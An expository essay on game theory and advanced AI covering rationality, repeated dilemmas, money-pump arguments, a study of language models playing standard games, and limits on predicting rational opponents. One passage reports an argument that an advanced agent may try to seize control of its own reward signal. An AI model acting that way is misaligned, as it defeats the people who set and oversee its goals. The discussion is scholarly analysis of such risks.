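# Game-theoretic reasoning in advanced AI systems: dealing with rational and irrational agents

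## What game theory means by a rational, self-interested player

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which one party's best choice depends on the choices of others, who are reasoning about that party in turn. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its first general form in 1944, and economists, biologists and philosophers have used it since. An AI system faces this kind of problem when it haggles over a price, plays poker or shares a road with other automated cars. Some people expect very capable AI systems to be rational and to pursue their own goals, and therefore to do well against both opponents that reason flawlessly and opponents that blunder. Whether that follows depends a good deal on what "rational" and "self-interested" mean, and game theorists use both words more narrowly than most people do.

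The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* uses a story about a river with three bridges to distinguish games from ordinary decisions. One bridge is safe, one lies under a cliff that sheds rocks, and one has cobras on it. A lone traveller only has to learn how dangerous each bridge is, because rocks and snakes do not adjust to anyone's plans. The problem changes if an armed pursuer waits on the far bank and must pick one bridge to watch. The safe bridge is no longer the obvious choice, since she will expect the traveller there, and she can also work through any argument for choosing another bridge.

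### Players, strategies and payoffs

A *player* is anything that chooses among actions in such a situation, whether a person, a firm, a country, a bee or a computer program. A *strategy* is a plan that specifies what the player will do in every position it could reach. If each player chooses only once, and all choose at the same time, a strategy is just an action. A chess strategy would have to cover too many positions to write down.

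A *payoff* is a number for how much a player values an outcome. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* lists money, being the winner and feeling guilty as consequences that a player might evaluate. For some arguments only the order of the numbers matters, but when outcomes depend on chance, their sizes matter too. A player's *expected payoff* from an action is the average of the possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. A player who values three outcomes at 1, 3 and 5 is therefore indifferent between getting the outcome worth 3 for certain and tossing a fair coin to decide between the other two. A payoff of 3 for one player need not represent the same value as a payoff of 3 for another.

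A *rational* player chooses the action with the highest expected payoff, given its beliefs. The definition requires nothing else, so the player doesn't have to be conscious, to deliberate, or to have reasonable goals.

A *self-interested* player acts only on its own payoffs. Those payoffs can represent any goal, so the term doesn't mean selfish, though people often read it that way. An agent that wants only to cure a disease is self-interested in the technical sense, even if it gives away everything it owns to get the cure. Players with unselfish goals can still work against each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two saints, one devoted to the starving children of Calcutta and the other to those of Bogotá, who each nominate a city to an aid agency. The agency gives the most if both name the same city, less if each names the other's, and the least if each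 names her own. Each saint does better for her children by naming her own city, whatever the other does, so both do this and receive the smallest donation.

An advanced AI system that is self-interested in this sense may be greedy or kind. Calling it self-interested does presuppose that its goals are stable enough to be worth writing down as payoffs. Game theory does not apply to an entity whose choices do not even roughly fit such goals.

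### Two games

Two small games illustrate most of the difficulties. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, the police hold two suspects in separate cells, and each can stay silent (cooperate with the other suspect) or confess (defect). Each entry in the payoff table lists the row player's payoff first.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

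A *best response* is the action that yields a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. If the other player cooperates, defecting yields 5 and cooperating yields 3. If the other player defects, defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 0. Defection is the best response either way, so cooperation is a *dominated* strategy, meaning that another strategy yields more whatever the others do. A rational player can see this from its own payoffs alone, without a theory of its opponent.

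A *Nash equilibrium*, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing its strategy alone. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, and it gives each player a payoff of 1, while mutual cooperation would give each 3. Economists call an outcome *efficient* when no change could benefit one player without harming another. Mutual defection is the only one of the four outcomes that is not efficient. Letting the suspects talk beforehand does not help, since each does best to promise silence and then confess. Letting one of them choose first does not help either, because the second mover gains by defecting against a partner who has already cooperated, and the first mover can foresee this.

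If the players care about each other, the payoffs should already include that concern, so it gives them no further reason to cooperate. Suppose instead that the numbers in the table were dollars, and that each player valued the other's dollars as much as its own. Mutual cooperation would then be worth 6 to each player, a lone defection 5 to each, and mutual defection 2. Cooperation would be the best response to either move, so the players would no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma. If each valued the other's dollars half as much as its own, the best response to cooperation would still be to defect (5 against 4.5), but the best response to defection would be to cooperate (2.5 against 1.5).

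That last pattern is the structure of *chicken*. Two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or dare the other to.

| Chicken | Other swerves | Other dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **Dare** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Neither action dominates here. If the other driver swerves, daring yields 5 and swerving yields 3. If the other driver dares, swerving yields 1 and daring ends in a crash. So there are two equilibria in which each driver picks a definite action, and in both, one driver dares and the other swerves. Both equilibria are efficient, but each driver prefers to be the one who dares. The definition of equilibrium doesn't determine which of the two will occur, so two rational drivers who each expect their preferred equilibrium will both dare and crash.

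Chicken has a third equilibrium, in *mixed strategies*. A mixed strategy is a set of probabilities over actions, such as daring two times in three, whereas a *pure* strategy is a single action chosen with certainty. Let *q* be the probability that the other driver dares. The expected payoff is then 3(1 − *q*) + 1*q*, or 3 − 2*q*, for swerving and 5(1 − *q*), or 5 − 5*q*, for daring. The two are equal when *q* is 2/3. If both drivers dare with that probability, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. They crash four times in nine, and each has an expected payoff of 5/3, a little over half of the 3 each would get if both swerved.

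Matching pennies shows more clearly than chicken why a player would randomise. Two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. A player whose choice the opponent can foresee will lose, and tossing the coin makes the choice impossible to foresee. Theorists disagree about what mixed strategies represent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) describes two interpretations. Some theorists take the players to be really randomising, while others take the probabilities to describe how unsure each player's opponents are about what that player will do. The second interpretation suits most real players better, since few of them use a random device to choose.

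### Ten rounds, reasoned backwards

Most dealings involve more than one move. Suppose two players play the prisoner's dilemma ten times, both knowing that there will be ten rounds, and each learns after every round what the other did. The prospect of future punishment might seem enough to make them cooperate.

*Backward induction* is the method of solving such a game by starting from the last round. In round 10 there are no later rounds to affect, so the players face the single game in the table, and both defect. In round 9, both can foresee that they will each get 1 in round 10 whatever they do now. Their choice is therefore the original table with 1 added to every number: 4 each for cooperating, 6 for a lone defector and 1 for its partner, and 2 each for defecting. Adding the same amount to every number does not change which choice is better, so defection still dominates. The same holds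 in round 8, where the players add 2 to every number, and in each earlier round back to round 1. They therefore defect in all ten rounds and collect 10 each, whereas steady cooperation would have given them 30 each.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that each player knows a great deal about the other. A player only has to be rational to defect in round 10. In round 9, it must also know that the other player is rational to be sure that good behaviour will earn nothing in round 10. In round 8, it must know that the other player knows this about it. By round 1, the argument requires nine layers of such knowledge. Theorists usually assume an unlimited number of layers, called *common knowledge of rationality*, in which every player is rational, every player knows this, every player knows that every player knows it, and so on without end. This is a much stronger assumption than each player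 knowing that the others are rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who each know that their teacher will be late but think that nobody else does. Once one of them says it aloud, they all know that they all know.

Aumann (1995), in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality*, proved that players with common knowledge of rationality reach the backward-induction outcome in games where they move one at a time and see every earlier move. The ten-round dilemma has simultaneous choices, so the theorem covers only a variant in which the players take turns. Ken Binmore, who had questioned backward induction in 1987, maintained that rational players would not necessarily keep following it after someone had deviated from it. Suppose that a partner has cooperated for seven rounds. Backward induction requires the player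 to expect a rational defection in round 8 from someone who, by the same reasoning, should never have cooperated. The economist Reinhard Selten addressed this problem by treating each surprising move as an accidental slip that is no evidence about the next move, but seven slips in a row are hard to believe.

The literature has not settled the point. Dekel and Gul's *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* found papers that drew apparently contradictory conclusions from the same assumption, with some holding that it implies backward induction and others that it is inconsistent in such games. Sobel's *Backward-Induction Arguments* (1993) defended a version of the argument for ideal players but stressed that it implies little about ordinary, imperfect ones.

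That seems right, and a slight imperfection is enough. Suppose a player thinks there is some chance *p* that its partner will cooperate until someone defects on it and then defect for good, and that otherwise the partner will defect throughout. Defecting from the start earns 14 against the conditional cooperator (5, then nine rounds at 1) and 10 against the constant defector. A player that instead cooperates until round 10, but defects from then on if its partner defects, earns 32 against the conditional cooperator (nine rounds at 3, then 5) and 9 against the constant defector. This second strategy risks 1 to gain 18, so it has the higher expected payoff whenever *p* is above 1/19, or about 5 per cent. A perfectly rational player with slight doubts that its partner will always defect should therefore cooperate for most of the game. If neither player knows which round will be the last, they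 cannot reason backwards from it at all.

### Three kinds of irrationality

An *irrational* player fails to choose the action that would maximise its own expected payoff. It may fail in different ways, and an opponent has to deal with each differently.

With *random error*, a player intends one action but has a small probability of taking another. Nobody can predict a particular slip, but a sensible opponent takes the rate of slips into account. Suppose two actions each yield 10 if the other player acts as intended, but if it slips, the first yields 5 and the second only 2. The two actions are equally good if the other player never slips, but the first is better if there is any chance that it will.

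*Systematic bias* is error with a pattern, such as showing heads six times in ten at matching pennies, and an opponent can learn the pattern. In laboratory prisoner's dilemmas that the experimenter intends as single encounters, people tend to cooperate at first and learn to defect after some rounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this to experience, since most of the dilemmas people face in daily life are repeated ones with people they know. A player who cooperates may be mistaken about the game, or may care about the other person, in which case the experimenter has written down the wrong payoffs. Such findings call for caution because a few choices will often fit both explanations.

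*Limited depth of reasoning* means that the player follows a chain of inference correctly but stops after a few steps. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, the American military research institute, ran into this in 1950, when they had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times in succession. The pair did not settle into constant defection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), Nash commented on a draft of their report that one should not expect people to reason backwards through a hundred moves. In the ten-round game, a player who can manage only two steps will cooperate through round 8 and defect in rounds 9 and 10. The best response to such a player is to stay exactly one step ahead: cooperate through round 7, then defect, for a total of 28. Defecting one round later yields 26. Defecting from the very beginning,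 as backward induction would have it, yields only 14 if the other player retaliates. (Economists have built formal models of players with a fixed depth of reasoning.)

The more sophisticated-looking strategy can be the worse one because of how rationality is defined. A rational player gives the best response to what it expects the others to do, so it has no reason to play its part in an equilibrium unless it expects them to play theirs. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker held that games call for no special concept of rationality, because a player can form beliefs about other agents' acts as it would about natural disasters or any other uncertain facts. In chicken, the equilibrium mixture is to dare two times in three. Against a driver who dares half the time, the best response is always to dare, which has an expected payoff of 2.5, compared with 2 for swerving. Against one who dares four times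 in five, the best response is always to swerve, which has an expected payoff of 1.4, compared with 1 for daring. A driver who mistakes the second opponent for the first will dare, which is rational given that belief, but will average 1 instead of 1.4.

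## The argument that advanced AI would master strategic interaction

A driver who misjudges the opponent in chicken pays for the mistake. A very capable AI system would presumably misjudge its opponents less often, so some people expect it to come out ahead in its dealings with others. Three premises lie behind that expectation:

1. An advanced AI system would pursue its goals as a rational, self-interested agent.
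2. It would master strategic reasoning without anyone teaching it.
3. This mastery would secure it good outcomes, whether or not the others it deals with are rational.

Each premise could fail while the others hold. A system might understand games perfectly but have no stable goals to pursue in them. It might also be rational and skilled and still get a bad outcome, as two rational drivers in a game of chicken will crash if each expects the other to swerve. Whether an advanced AI would be rational and whether it would need a teacher are questions about the AI itself, but whether skill leads to good outcomes depends on what happens when capable agents bargain with and threaten one another.

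### The money-pump argument

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. One is a drive to self-improvement, which gives a system a reason to clarify its goals before it changes itself. In a talk on the paper, published as Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he gave the example of a chess program that should also play checkers. Before each action, it must decide which game to play and how much weight to give each. It can settle all such conflicts by assigning every outcome a number for how desirable it is. Economists call this assignment a *utility function*, and game theorists call its numbers payoffs. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to represent their goals this way and to approximate rational economic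 behaviour.

Numbers are a convenient way to weigh goals, but that doesn't show that a capable system must act as if it assigned them. The usual argument that it must do so relies on the *money pump*, a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one and that together leave it with a certain loss. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) describes an agent that will pay a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. It ends up with an apple again, but 3 pence poorer. If it begins with £1 and nothing changes its mind, a trader can repeat the cycle 33 times, leaving it with the apple and one penny.

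Nobody can do this to an agent that assigns a fixed value to each item. Suppose it values the apple at 5 pence, the banana at 7 and the carrot at 10. It will pay up to 2 pence to swap the apple for the banana and up to 3 more to swap the banana for the carrot, but it will demand at least 5 pence to swap the carrot for the apple. These amounts cancel out over the full circle of trades, whatever the three values are.

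Circular preferences are only one way to lack a utility function. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent acts as if it were maximising expected payoff if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

- *Completeness*: given any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
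- *Independence*: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a 30 per cent chance of A to a 30 per cent chance of B, provided that the remaining 70 per cent brings the same thing in both cases.
- *Continuity*: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C once the chance of A is high enough, and will keep B if the chance of C is high enough.

According to the full argument, a trader could pump an agent that violated any of these conditions, and an advanced AI would not leave itself open to this, so it would act as an expected-payoff maximiser. In Bales's reconstruction, AI would avoid pumps because of competition. Developers work hard to make their systems competent and drop the ones that are not, and a system is not very competent if it pays for a series of trades that leaves it with what it had at the start.

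### Objections to the argument

AI safety researchers have often cited "coherence theorems" as proof that an agent must either maximise expected payoff or follow some strategy that is worse by its own standards. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) examined the theorems they cited and found none with that conclusion. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not address losses. "Dutch book" arguments concern bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated policies, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

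Thornley mainly challenges completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. If it were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg and the dollar to the album. But the dollar may well not create a preference, in which case the agent has what Thornley calls a *preferential gap*. Numerical payoffs cannot represent this attitude, because if the egg and the album had equal payoffs, the egg plus a dollar would have a higher payoff than the album.

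A trader can try to pump such an agent. The agent starts with the egg and a dollar, and since it doesn't prefer these to the album, it may trade them for the album. Since it doesn't prefer the album to the egg alone, it may then trade the album for the egg, losing a dollar for nothing. But its preferences don't force it to make both trades. If it follows the rule of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down, it will keep the album. Thornley showed that this rule never requires an agent to act against its own preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can reason backwards from the last one. An agent can therefore avoid every pump of this kind by following the rule, even though it has no utility function.

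One commenter on the post thought Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly, and replied with a proof that if an agent puts a price on every switch between two states of the world and cannot be money-pumped, its preferences are not cyclic. Thornley accepted the proof but answered that the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem requires more than acyclic preferences. The commenter had already noted that the proof assumes complete preferences by giving the agent a price for every switch. By the end, they disagreed mostly about terminology. Both held that anyone who uses such theorems to argue that AI would be dangerous must also show that the AI would have goals.

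Bales doubts that advanced AI would avoid every pump even if pumps existed for all four conditions. (For continuity, the nearest thing to a pump is an agent that will pay a penny to escape an arbitrarily small risk, which is odd but not a certain loss.) Suppose that on a company board Alice prefers X to Y to Z, Bob prefers Y to Z to X and Carol prefers Z to X to Y. One majority then prefers X to Y, another prefers Y to Z and another prefers Z to X. The board's preferences are circular, yet companies that vote this way survive in ruthless markets. A pump does harm only if somebody knows the agent's preferences, wants to take advantage of them and has the right goods to trade. People mostly exploit others through lies, threats or superior knowledge, and perfectly consistent preferences don't protect against any of these. Developers could also spend the effort that consistency requires on making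 the system better at, say, finance, and exact maximisation is computationally intractable for an agent that represents the world in fine detail.

Bales's last objection is that any behaviour is compatible with maximising expected payoff. The agent with the fruit may prefer a banana at noon to an apple at noon, a carrot at one o'clock to a banana at one o'clock, and an apple at two o'clock to a carrot at two o'clock. It then gets what it wants for its 3 pence. Predicting what an agent will do therefore requires already knowing something about its goals.

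Bales concludes that the pressure to avoid money pumps would push advanced AI towards approximating a maximiser, especially where others are likely to try to exploit it. This is weaker than the premise that advanced AI would be rational, but it may be enough for game theory, which requires only that choices roughly fit some set of payoffs. The argument does not identify those payoffs, which an opponent would need to know.

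### How 25 language models played

Existing systems offer some evidence. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 language models from seven developers play 38 standard games. The study reports 51,906 trials and 826,990 decisions. Each prompt gave the rules in words, the number of rounds and the history of play, and labelled the options with neutral letters such as J and F. Sixteen of the models, mostly cheaper ones, played each other, themselves and a set of fixed strategies, with five trials for each pairing in each game. The nine frontier models met only fixed strategies, once each per game. (The trial counts that Affonso gives for the two groups add up to nearly 58,000, which doesn't match the total.)

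The models behaved similarly to one another in competitive and coordination games. Their coordination scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 and their competitiveness scores from 0.28 to 0.38, with no consistent difference between developers. They came close to the equilibrium mixture in matching pennies. In auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid, they bid honestly, which is the best strategy. Their scores for strategic depth varied more, from 0.54 to 0.90. These scores were based partly on the beauty contest, a game won by the player who guesses closest to a fraction, such as two-thirds, of the average guess.

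Cooperation was another matter. In the prisoner's dilemma and similar games, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5 per cent of the time. For comparison, people cooperate in about 37 per cent of single prisoner's dilemmas. Three models illustrate the main patterns:

| Model | Cooperated overall | After the other cooperated | After the other defected | In the last round |
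|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | under 2.7% |

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9 per cent of the time in round 1 and stayed above 54 per cent through round 9, then defected every time in round 10. Gemini 3.1 Pro's cooperation also dropped to zero in round 10. In their written reasoning, the Gemini 3 models often mentioned trust and reputation until round 9, then switched to words like "strategic" and "defect" in round 10. This is how a player that cares only about its own points should treat a partner who returns cooperation. One of the fixed strategies was *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move. Affonso's main version has the same payoffs and number of rounds as the repeated dilemma described earlier, so cooperating with such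 a partner until the last round again earns more than twice as much as constant defection. GPT-5 Nano almost always defected, which makes sense only if it expected partners whose choices would not depend on its own, or was nearly certain that they would defect anyway.

The behaviour of the Claude models is harder to interpret. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 still cooperated between 56 and 59 per cent of the time in the last round, when defecting yields a higher payoff and nobody can retaliate. People cooperate in that round 10 to 20 per cent of the time. Affonso suggests that these models value cooperation for its own sake, and they did mention fairness and mutual benefit in their reasoning to the end. Affonso also allows that they may not be inclined to apply backward induction. That could explain cooperation in round 5, but defecting in round 10 takes no backward induction, since a model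 only has to notice that no rounds are left.

Plain concern for the other player does not fit the results well either. If a model valued the other player's points as much as its own, cooperating would be its best response even to a defector, yet Opus 4.6 hardly ever cooperated after a defection. It may instead prefer to treat others as they have treated it, or it may just copy the other player's last move out of habit. Such a habit would be enough to produce the last-round figure. A player that cooperates 92.8 per cent of the time after cooperation and 4.5 per cent after defection will cooperate about 57 per cent of the time in round 10 if six in ten of its opponents cooperated in round 9. The decline from almost 100 per cent in round 1 might therefore be due to its opponents' hostile strategies rather than to any reasoning about the end of the game.

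Training probably accounts for much of the variation. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's Flash line it rose from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time, far more than its small relatives, and the larger Claude models cooperated about 70 per cent of the time, against 40 per cent for the small ones. One would expect the opposite if capability by itself made models maximise their own points. The comparison is rough, because most of the larger models faced only fixed strategies, while the smaller ones also faced each other. Because the rates change so much between generations, they are a poor guide to how later models will behave.

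These results don't show what the models want, if they want anything. The points in a prompt are payoffs only if the player values them, and a language model gets nothing for winning points. It may treat the game as a request to show how a decent person, or a clever one, would play. Affonso planned to vary the cover story and the goals given to the models, but did not run these conditions at scale. If Opus 4.6 defected when asked to earn as much as possible for a client, its cooperation here would show how it interprets an open-ended request and very little about its goals.

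### Whether anyone would have to teach it

Affonso attributes the similar scores in competitive games to the mathematical and logical text that all the developers use in training. If so, the models learned strategy from text written by people, although nobody set out to teach them. Some game-playing programs needed even less human help. Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, mentions TD-Gammon, which learned backgammon by playing against itself in the early 1990s, and AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go.

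There is also a theoretical reason to expect general ability to be sufficient. Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* describes an idealised agent that chooses the actions with the most expected reward in its environment, with no game theory programmed in. Hutter showed that in strictly competitive games with alternating moves and no chance, this agent plays *minimax*, choosing the move whose worst possible consequence is least bad. He also expected it to cope with opponents of limited rationality, because it treats them as part of the environment. The minimax result holds for an agent that already has the true probabilities of how its environment will respond. A real system would have to learn how its opponents behave, which is a large part of being good at games.

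Contributors to AI safety forums have argued about whether this extends to bargaining. Some hold that a superintelligence would not need humans to supply its theory of bargaining, because it would have every incentive to bargain well and would outdo anyone trying to work out the theory for it. Others answer that this treats superintelligence as an ideal reasoner. They say this assumption was sensible when nobody knew how such systems would come about, but that advanced AI now looks likely to develop from today's language models. Training would then give these systems bargaining habits, which they might apply without ever having reflected on them. For example, a system might look for deals that benefit both sides or for weaknesses in the other side, depending on whether its training partners were cooperative or hostile.

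The two sides disagree partly about timing. A superintelligence could replace its bad habits if it examined them before anything important depended on them. But reflection helps less when a game has several equilibria. Suppose two developers each train a system to play chicken against drivers who always swerve. Both systems learn to drive straight, which is the best response to every opponent they have met, and they crash when they meet each other. A cleverer system couldn't have found a theorem to prevent this, because game theory doesn't determine who should swerve in chicken. The systems needed a shared convention. This is why some who emphasise training want developers to pick one bargaining rule and train enough systems on it that later ones will adopt it as the obvious choice. A very capable system could often learn a convention by watching others, so the danger is greatest in first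 encounters and in those with no second chance. The claim that advanced AI won't need our help seems right for anything a player can work out from the payoffs alone.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an advanced agent may try to take control of its own reward signal. They assume that such an agent would probably beat a suboptimal one in a game. A struggle over the reward signal is close to *zero-sum*, meaning that one side gains what the other loses. AI's record in chess and Go makes the assumption plausible for such contests.

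The meaning of "beating" someone is less clear when both sides can gain. *Optimin achieves super-Nash performance* (Ismail, 2022) points out that the famous AI victories all came in zero-sum games, whereas most social interactions are not zero-sum. In many non-zero-sum games, people regularly earn more than the Nash equilibrium would give them, so an AI that just played the equilibrium could do worse than an ordinary person. *Exploring the constraints on artificial general intelligence* (Ismail, 2024) argues that an AI should count as general only if it is superhuman in these games too.

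*Political economy of superhuman AI* proves that under certain conditions no AI could meet this standard. Ismail requires a superhuman AI to earn more than a representative human in at least one game, never to earn less than the human in any game when they play repeatedly and swap roles, and never to play worse than the average person. His counterexample is the *centipede game*, in which two players take turns to stop or continue. Each decision to continue enlarges the total and raises the other player's payoff. Backward induction leads to stopping at the first move, but in long versions most people continue for a while and earn much more. An AI that usually stopped at once would therefore play worse than average. In a ten-move game, an AI that stopped immediately more than three times in four could expect to earn less than 4.5, which is below Ismail's threshold of 5 for average play. The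 AI therefore has to continue reasonably often, and a human who has read its code can then choose the best moment to stop and earn more than the AI.

The conditions heavily favour the human, who can read the AI's code and respond to it perfectly, while the AI cannot predict the human. Ismail accepts that a superhuman AI might be possible if any one of these conditions failed. His scoring also conflicts with the aim of a rational player, which is to maximise its own payoff rather than to beat the other player's. If the AI leaves with 9 and the human with 11, Ismail counts the AI as outperformed, even though it has earned far more than the 2 it would have got by stopping at the first move.

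## Predicting a rational opponent

The human in Ismail's proof could read the AI's code, and so knew how it would play. Most players know less about their opponents. Suppose a player knows only the payoffs, that its opponent is rational, and that the opponent knows the same about it. In some games this is enough to work out the opponent's move exactly, while in others it doesn't rule out any of the opponent's moves.

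### What rationality rules out

In the following game it is enough.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4, 1 | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 2, 4 | 1, 2 | 5, 1 |

Centre yields the column player more than Right in both rows (3 rather than 2, and 2 rather than 1), so a rational column player never chooses Right. Once the row player realises this, it stops aiming for the 5 in the bottom right corner and chooses Top, which yields it more than Bottom against both Left and Centre. The column player can follow this reasoning too, so it expects Top and chooses Centre, and each player gets 3.

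In 1984, the economists Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently worked out how far such reasoning can go. A strategy is *rationalizable* if it is a best response to some belief about the opponent, where that belief gives weight only to strategies that are themselves best responses to some such belief, and so on indefinitely. In a two-player game, these are the strategies that remain after repeated deletion of dominated strategies, including those dominated only by a mixed strategy. Common knowledge of rationality implies only that the players will choose rationalizable strategies.

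In chicken, neither driver has a dominated strategy to delete. A driver who expects the other to swerve should dare. He can justify that expectation by supposing that she expects him to dare, as he plans to. She can reason the same way about him. All four outcomes, including the crash, are therefore compatible with common knowledge of rationality.

In 1995, Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger identified conditions that guarantee a Nash equilibrium. If two rational players each know what the other will do, they are in equilibrium almost by definition. If they are unsure of each other's actions, their beliefs about those actions form a Nash equilibrium when both know the payoffs, both know that both are rational, and each player knows what probabilities the other assigns to that player's actions. With three or more players, the theorem also requires that they started from the same prior beliefs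 and that their beliefs about one another's actions are common knowledge. It does not require common knowledge of rationality. The demanding condition is knowing what the other player expects, which nobody can deduce from the payoffs in chicken.

### Learning what to expect

Players who meet repeatedly might learn to predict each other. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) studies players who know their own payoffs and play the same game forever. Each player starts with probabilities for the strategies its opponent might be using, updates them by Bayes' rule after every round, and best-responds to its current beliefs. If these beliefs contain a *grain of truth*, meaning that each player assigns positive probability to the strategy its opponent actually chose, the players come to predict future play accurately and to play approximately as in a Nash equilibrium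 of the repeated game.

The grain can be tiny because the evidence from each round compounds. Suppose a player gives the opponent's true strategy a probability of 1 in 1,000, and its other hypotheses together predict no better than a coin toss. If the true strategy predicts every move correctly, its odds double each round. They are about even after 10 rounds and exceed 1,000 to 1 in its favor after 20.

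Predicting a rational opponent is difficult because each player's strategy depends on its beliefs about the other, who is also learning. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a case where this causes no trouble. In an endless prisoner's dilemma, each player believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round, which may never come, or until someone defects, and will then defect for ever. The best response to any such belief is a strategy of the same form, which cooperates until the other's defection seems close enough and then defects first. Each player therefore does something the other thought possible, and they end up either cooperating for ever or defecting for ever, depending on their initial beliefs. With the payoffs used earlier, two suspicious players may learn to predict each other perfectly while earning 1 a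 round instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating.

This no longer works if the players also consider tit-for-tat possible, because the best response may then be a strategy that neither player considered. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large set of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same set.

### Why matching pennies defeats prediction

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, imagine two people who play matching pennies every day for small prizes such as an ice cream or a milk shake. We call the player who wins if the coins match Ann, and the player who wins if they differ Ben. Neither knows how much the other likes each prize, and we assume for now that each cares only about the current day's prize.

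Ben has been alternating, so Ann expects tails and decides to show tails. If Ben predicts this, he will show heads, and her prediction will be wrong. If she foresees that and switches to heads, his prediction will be wrong. No pair of definite choices allows both to be right, so at least one of them must randomise and the other must know the probabilities. But a rational player randomises only between options with exactly equal expected payoffs. If Ben thinks Ann will show heads with probability 0.127, he will randomise only if his tastes for the prizes make him indifferent between heads and tails at exactly that probability. When tastes can fall anywhere in a continuous range, the probability of this is zero, so on any given day at least one of them is predicting badly.

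Foster and Young proved that patience does not ensure that rational players learn to predict each other. Their theorem covers two-player zero-sum games in which every equilibrium mixes all the actions and the payoffs vary slightly at random, with each player knowing only its own variations. It holds however much the players care about the future and for any learning rule based on observed actions. With probability one, at least one player never learns to predict, meaning that the average squared error of its forecasts does not shrink to zero, and play does not come close to equilibrium. According to the published abstract of *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, the forecasts are substantially wrong a positive fraction of the time.

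The economist John Nachbar had raised the problem for Bayesian players in 1997. Suppose Ann and Ben each believe that the other shows heads with some fixed but unknown probability. Each responds by always showing the side that the evidence so far favors, and switches when the evidence shifts. Neither behaves in a way the other thought possible. As Foster and Young recount, Nachbar argued that in games like this it is hard to find any plausible family of beliefs that includes the players' own best responses.

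An outside observer may still notice regularities. For example, if each player responds to how often the other has chosen each action in the past, their long-run frequencies approach the equilibrium mixture even though their daily predictions keep failing.

The impossibility also depends on players maximising their payoffs exactly. Suppose the stake is a dollar and personal taste changes each payoff by at most a cent. If Ann and Ben both toss their coins every day, each predicts the other's probabilities perfectly, and each loses at most a cent a day by not choosing the slightly better side. Perfectly rational players would pursue that cent, which would make them unpredictable to each other. A real agent, human or artificial, could easily ignore such a small gain.

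### An oracle for mutual prediction

If two programs each try to predict the other by running its code, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and neither finishes. Leike and colleagues avoid this with a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. For example, a program can query the oracle about whether some program outputs 1 with a probability above one half. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is higher and no if it is lower, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly one half.

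That exception covers a program that queries the oracle for the program's own more likely output, then produces the other. Any definite answer would be false. If the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 half the time, so neither answer is wrong. Likewise, in the equilibrium of matching pennies, each player chooses heads half the time, so neither choice is better for the other player.

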